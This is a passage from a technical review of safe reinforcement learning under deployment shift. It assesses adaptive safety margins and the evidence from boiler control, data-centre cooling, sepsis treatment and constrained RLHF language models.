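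*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) cites tests in which disturbing the actions harmed offline-trained policies more than online-trained ones. It attributes this to the data, because an offline policy can learn to compensate for a disturbance only if the logs contain suitable responses and their outcomes.

SPiDR's margin doesn't transfer directly to this setting either. A designer could fit several models to the warehouse logs and penalise differences between their predictions, but those differences would shrink as the logs grew, even if the floor was about to change. SPiDR's models differ because a person specified a range of physical conditions. A designer with logs also has to specify such a range, or collect logs from several buildings.

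### Adjusting the margin after deployment

An operator can start with a moderate margin and change it when the robot's behaviour changes, instead of planning for every plausible floor. This takes time and requires a reliable measurement of cost during use. Suppose polish raises the average from 20 contacts per episode to 28, with a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is an average of 25. A test that has a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the average is now above the limit needs about 120 episodes, during which the robot makes about 360 more contacts than the limit allows. Detecting a rise from a known average of 20 takes only about 17 episodes, so an operator should react to a change before it is certain that the robot breaks the limit.

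Checking predictions at every step is faster. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this with a filter learned from recorded data. The filter predicts how safe the next action is and hands control to a cautious backup policy if the prediction is too low. One step later, the new observation gives a better estimate, which shows how far the prediction was too optimistic. The filter's margin is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of these past errors, and αₜ changes after every step:

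αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate that the designer accepts, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, one error above the margin lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the margin. Undoing that change takes 19 steps without another such error.

The method guarantees only a long-run rate. If αₜ starts at 0.05, the share of misses over T steps differs from 5% by at most 0.96/(0.01T), so it can reach 14.6% over the first 1,000 steps and 5.1% over 100,000. The filter identifies misses by comparing two of its own learned estimates, not by recording collisions. If it doesn't recognise a glass door as an obstacle, the later estimate won't reveal the danger either. The method also doesn't certify that the backup policy is safe.

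In two simulated driving tasks with camera images, this filter led to fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Because the filter learned from a dataset collected beforehand, this is some of the closest evidence on how an offline-trained safety method performs when conditions change. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) instead steers the system away from unfamiliar regions altogether. That works for an unfamiliar aisle, but if polish makes the whole building unfamiliar, the system may have no familiar region to drive in.

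Adaptive margins can also reduce violations without keeping a larger distance everywhere. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) compared fixed constraints with ones that respond to current and predicted conditions, in a system that keeps learning as its environment changes. Under the strongest changes, adaptive constraints reduced the average violation count from 4.76 to 1.55 and lowered reward by 8%. The adaptive version kept slightly less clearance overall.

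Adjusting only in response to evidence is too late to prevent the first violations. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports bursts of violations when a system encounters unfamiliar conditions. Its method reduces them by treating a region as unsafe if conditions there are likely to change faster than the system can adapt. A designer could similarly keep the robot out of newly polished aisles until it has measured its braking distance elsewhere.

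Monitoring can also show that a margin is larger than necessary. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents a method that starts from a conservative policy, which can come from offline data, and keeps learning in use. On real hardware, the method roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. For the warehouse, this would mean starting with a policy that makes about 5 contacts per episode, as the careful operators did, and allowing faster driving as evidence from the new floor accumulates.

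If the robot's policy takes the cost limit as an input, the operator can also request a lower limit when contacts rise. But a given limit may not lead to the same number of contacts as it did on the old floor. If even the most careful policy now makes more than 25 contacts, the operator has to stop the robot or restore the floor.

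## Evidence from industrial plants, medicine and language models

Almost all the offline-trained policies described so far acted only in simulators. Two projects with overlapping authors used such policies to control real coal-fired boilers and cool a real data centre. In medicine, researchers usually test policies on old records. Language models are easier to test, since a program can generate and score thousands of answers before any user sees one.

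### Coal-fired boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends control settings for coal-fired power stations. All three CPQ authors were on the team. The reward is a weighted average of combustion efficiency (80%) and reduction in nitrogen oxide emissions (20%). Safety costs arise when load, internal pressure or temperature goes outside its limits.

The algorithm adds these costs together, using weights that experts chose, and keeps the expected discounted total below a single limit. A policy can therefore offset more violations of one kind with fewer of another. If pressure and temperature violations have equal weight, ten pressure violations count the same as five of each. Only a separate limit for each cost would prevent this.

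The training data covered one to two years of operation, with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. A neural network learned from these records to simulate the plant, and the policy trained on both real and simulated steps. To test a simulated step, the algorithm makes small random changes to the simulator's input and discards the step if the output varies too much. For the remaining steps, an autoencoder estimates how densely the records cover the situation. If this density p is below a threshold p₀, the algorithm divides the reward by

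1 + k(p₀ − p)

With k = 5, the value in the team's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward.

This pessimism applies only to reward. The algorithm uses the simulator's predicted costs unchanged and doesn't aim below the cost limit. The lower reward makes unfamiliar settings less attractive, but if the simulator underestimates their cost, the Lagrange multiplier still falls as if they were safe. In a test with a simulated running robot, the policy's cost stayed below each of three limits. As in the CPQ experiments, the cost was joint torque, which was easy to predict.

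In the power stations, operators applied the recommendations by hand in tests of about one to two hours. Zhan and colleagues report that, across six load settings at two stations, the maximum gain in combustion efficiency within about an hour ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. They estimate that an improvement of 0.5% in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

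Most of these figures are the largest increase over the initial value during a test, which overstates the typical gain. If efficiency fluctuated randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings would be about 0.3 points above the average even with a policy that had no effect. The tests also had no comparison period in which operators worked without the recommendations.

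The evidence on safety is weaker still. Zhan and colleagues state that all four stations that installed the system operated safely and that industry experts approved it, but they don't count limit violations or show how close the plants came to their limits. The system displays its recommended settings on a screen, and operators can ignore them. If operators rejected dangerous recommendations, the plants would have stayed safe even with an unsafe policy, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

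The team left out very old data because equipment changes and wears out, and it designed the system to be retrained every few months. Retraining addresses deployment shift, but it corrects the policy only after new data have accumulated.

### Data-centre cooling

A policy that controls cooling while it learns could overheat servers, so Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training in a simulator instead. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy using only logs. Every five minutes, their policy sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The logs covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, but they contained little variety because staff had rarely adjusted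 the old controllers' settings.

The air in front of the servers had to stay below 25°C. Instead of a constraint, the reward contains a penalty for each temperature sensor, proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

With T in degrees Celsius, the penalty is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 27°C. It starts below the limit, which creates a small implicit margin. But each further degree adds at most 1, however hot the room gets, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh a violation. The penalty works like a fixed λ, and the team acknowledges that it may not ensure safety under special conditions.

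Other precautions limited how much the policy could change. Training penalised actions that differed from the recorded ones, and actions for which a model that predicts temperatures forwards in time was inconsistent with one that predicts them backwards, since both should follow the same physics. In use, the system averaged the policy's last five outputs, which prevents abrupt changes but also delays an emergency response. If the policy's output suddenly switches to full cooling, the units make only a fifth of the change at first and take 20 minutes to complete it.

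The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four units in each room, while the old controllers ran the rest. The table shows the energy savings as the policy controlled more units.

| Units under the policy | Test period | Saving, room A | Saving, room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Three daytime tests in May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | Six days in September | 16% | 16% |
| All 11 in room A, all 10 in room B | 24 hours in room A, 55 in room B, in autumn | 21% | 20% |

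The savings are reductions in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers'. All use two days in May as the baseline, so the autumn figures may partly reflect other changes since then. In two further autumn tests, energy use also fell when the policy took over, while server load and water temperature stayed stable. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could shift work to the chilled-water system, whose energy use the ratio excludes, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in that system's pump speed or water temperature.

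The team ran the policy for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 and observed no temperature violations. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 13 violations a year. The 2,000 hours also combine tests with different numbers of units, so the evidence for full control is weaker.

The room also stayed well below the temperature limit. In a comparison of two-day periods, the policy kept the air in front of the servers slightly cooler than the old controllers had, so it didn't save energy by letting the room get warmer. The savings more likely came from better coordination, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed and use a quarter of the power. The trial is good evidence that the policy can save energy safely in this data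 centre, but it provides little evidence of how the policy behaves when it has to operate near the limit.

The team had more freedom in a separate test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the methods it compared, one of them a common offline algorithm, saved energy but controlled temperature poorly. The team's own policy had no violations in six-hour tests at three load levels. Multiplying its temperature penalty by 5 or 10 hardly changed energy use, so it seems the policy could be made more cautious in this room without using much more energy.

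Both accounts come from the developers. Global Data Solutions, which employs some of the authors, helped fund the cooling study. That study describes no procedure for staff to override individual commands, although the operator decided how many units the policy could control.

### Treatment policies judged on past patients

Medical studies usually judge a new policy by off-policy evaluation on past patients' records. The estimate they use to decide whether the policy is safe therefore needs a safety margin itself.

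In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used records from 18,923 intensive-care stays to study sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, their policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The costs represent blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

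The reward is 1 divided by an organ failure score that goes up to 24. Lowering the score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, but lowering it from 12 to 11 adds only about 0.008. The reported 51% increase in reward could therefore come mainly from patients who were less ill.

The method also limits how often the policy may enter combinations of patient state and treatment that are rare in the records. Restricting treatments alone would not be enough, because a series of ordinary doses can lead to a condition that the records hardly cover. The policy matched the doctors' decisions 55% of the time with this limit and almost never without it.

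One theorem says how far to tighten the cost limits. The explicit margin must cover the error of the estimated patient model, which includes a term proportional to

√(log(1/δ) / (N·h^(2n+m)))

N is the number of records, h is the width over which the model smooths the data, n is the number of state features and m is the number of treatments. With 13 features and two treatments, the exponent is 28. The study has at most about 380,000 records, so for h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 the square root is about 46. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 80 billion records, so the theorem cannot give a usable margin for these data.

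The guarantee that the policy stays within familiar situations has a more basic problem. Its proof infers that the learned region lies inside another region from its smaller volume, which does not follow. The formula in the theorem also differs from the one derived in the proof. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires 13 records, while the proof's requires about 15,000.

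To evaluate the policy, Yan and colleagues simulated patients with a model that predicts the next state from similar past cases. Estimated mortality was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% under the doctors' treatment. But the policy had also trained in a model of this kind, so it could learn to exploit the model's errors, and the same errors could then improve its results in the evaluation. If the records contained only three very sick patients who received an unusual dose, and all three happened to survive, training would favour that dose and the evaluation would make it look safe.

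The two restricted policies that trained in the patient model had estimated mortality of 1.4% and 2.3%, compared with 4.8% to 5.5% for four policies that trained directly on the records. The first two may treat patients better, or they may only be better adapted to the patient model, which was also used to evaluate them.

Missing information can also bias training and evaluation. The state features don't include blood pressure, which vasopressors are given to raise. Suppose doctors give high doses mainly to patients with low blood pressure, of whom 20% die, and low doses to the others, of whom 4% die. A model without blood pressure data would estimate that high doses are five times as deadly, even if they save lives. A margin for sampling error doesn't cover this bias, and more records of the same kind wouldn't remove it. A randomised trial could measure the effect directly because it would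 assign treatments by chance.

### A statistical test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply the Seldonian test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The policy is the language model, the state is a user's prompt and the action is the whole response. Each episode has only one step, so errors cannot accumulate as they do for a robot.

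Two further models score the responses. A reward model learns from pairs in which people marked the more helpful response, and a cost model from pairs in which they marked the more harmful one. For responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the cost model C estimates the probability that y₁ is the more harmful as

1 / (1 + e^(−(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))))

If y₁ scores 2 points higher, this is 88%.

Training maximises the reward while keeping a deliberately high estimate of the average cost below the limit κ, normally zero:

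average cost + (4t/√B + 2t′/√n) · s ≤ κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, B is the number of responses in a training batch and n is the number of prompts set aside for the test. The values t and t′ come from Student's t-distribution and are about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. After training, the model answers the n test prompts, and the method returns the model only if a t-test confirms that its average cost is below κ.

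Training uses a much larger safety margin than the final test requires. If s is 5, B is 64 and n is 4,000, the training target is about 3.4 below the limit, whereas the test requires a margin of only 0.1. The small training batches account for most of this difference.

The new language model is easier to test than the warehouse robot. It can answer the held-out prompts itself, so the test needs no importance weights. But the cost model must score the new model's responses, which may differ from those it was trained on.

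Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters using a public set of preference pairs. They compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses the same kind of cost limit without the margin or the final test. The cost model classed at least 97% of the new method's responses as safe. When both methods' responses were safe, the reward model scored the new method's response higher 70% of the time for one trained model and 92% for another.

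GPT-4, a separate language model, also compared responses to 100 new prompts for one of the three models. It rated the new method's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30, and rated the rest as ties. On harmlessness, it favored the new method by 46 to 29, which is only borderline evidence of a difference.

The team checked the guarantee by running the method 30 times on the smallest model, with κ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every run returned a model, and all 30 models were safe according to the cost model's scores on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, the failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. Since no candidate failed the test, the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

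A second experiment shows more clearly why the margin matters. The team trained one model with each method at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment doesn't show how often either method would fail.

The guarantee covers the average cost score on prompts like those in the test. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, 21% of responses still score above zero.

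The guarantee also depends on the cost model's scores being correct. More test prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the cost model wrongly gives low scores to a kind of harm. The meaning of zero is also uncertain, because the cost model learns only from differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions about the training pairs unchanged, but it would turn an average of −4 into 1, which breaks the limit. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. These terms can help to fix the zero point, but the new method leaves them out.

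Finally, the mix of prompts users send after release may differ from the mix used in testing. Suppose the average cost is 20 on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and −1 on all others. If 1% of the test prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers, the average cost is −0.79 and the model passes. If that share rises to 5% after release, the average becomes 0.05 and exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a constant mix of prompts.

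### Few policies and no comparison group

The studies differ mainly in whether the policy acted on a real system and what measured its safety.

| Study | Where the policy acted | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Power stations, through human operators | Developers' statement, without a count of violations |
| Cooling | Server rooms, directly | Temperature sensors |
| Sepsis | Simulated patients | A model built from past records |
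| Language models | Held-out prompts, without users | A learned cost model |

Only the cooling study reports direct measurements against a safety limit while a policy controlled a working facility, and it covers just two rooms in one data centre. It also cannot show what the temperatures would have been on the same days under the old controllers. In its longest direct comparison, the policy ran four units for two weeks, then the old controllers ran them for two weeks. Switching between the policy and the old controllers on randomly chosen days would have better balanced differences in weather and server load. For sepsis and language models, researchers can use a computer to compare policies on the same starting cases, but the result depends on the model that scores the policies.

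Published trials may also be safer than typical ones, because a company has little reason to publicise a policy that overheated its servers. Suppose 20 sites try a policy, five have a violation, and only the other 15 publish. Readers would see 15 trials without a violation and conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 18% of sites have one, when the true share is 25%.

The same selection may affect reported savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 40% reduction in Google's cooling energy, reported in 2016, was later criticized for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other facilities. The paper lists evaluation, learning from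 offline data and satisfying constraints among the main difficulties. A review of data-centre energy use, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.
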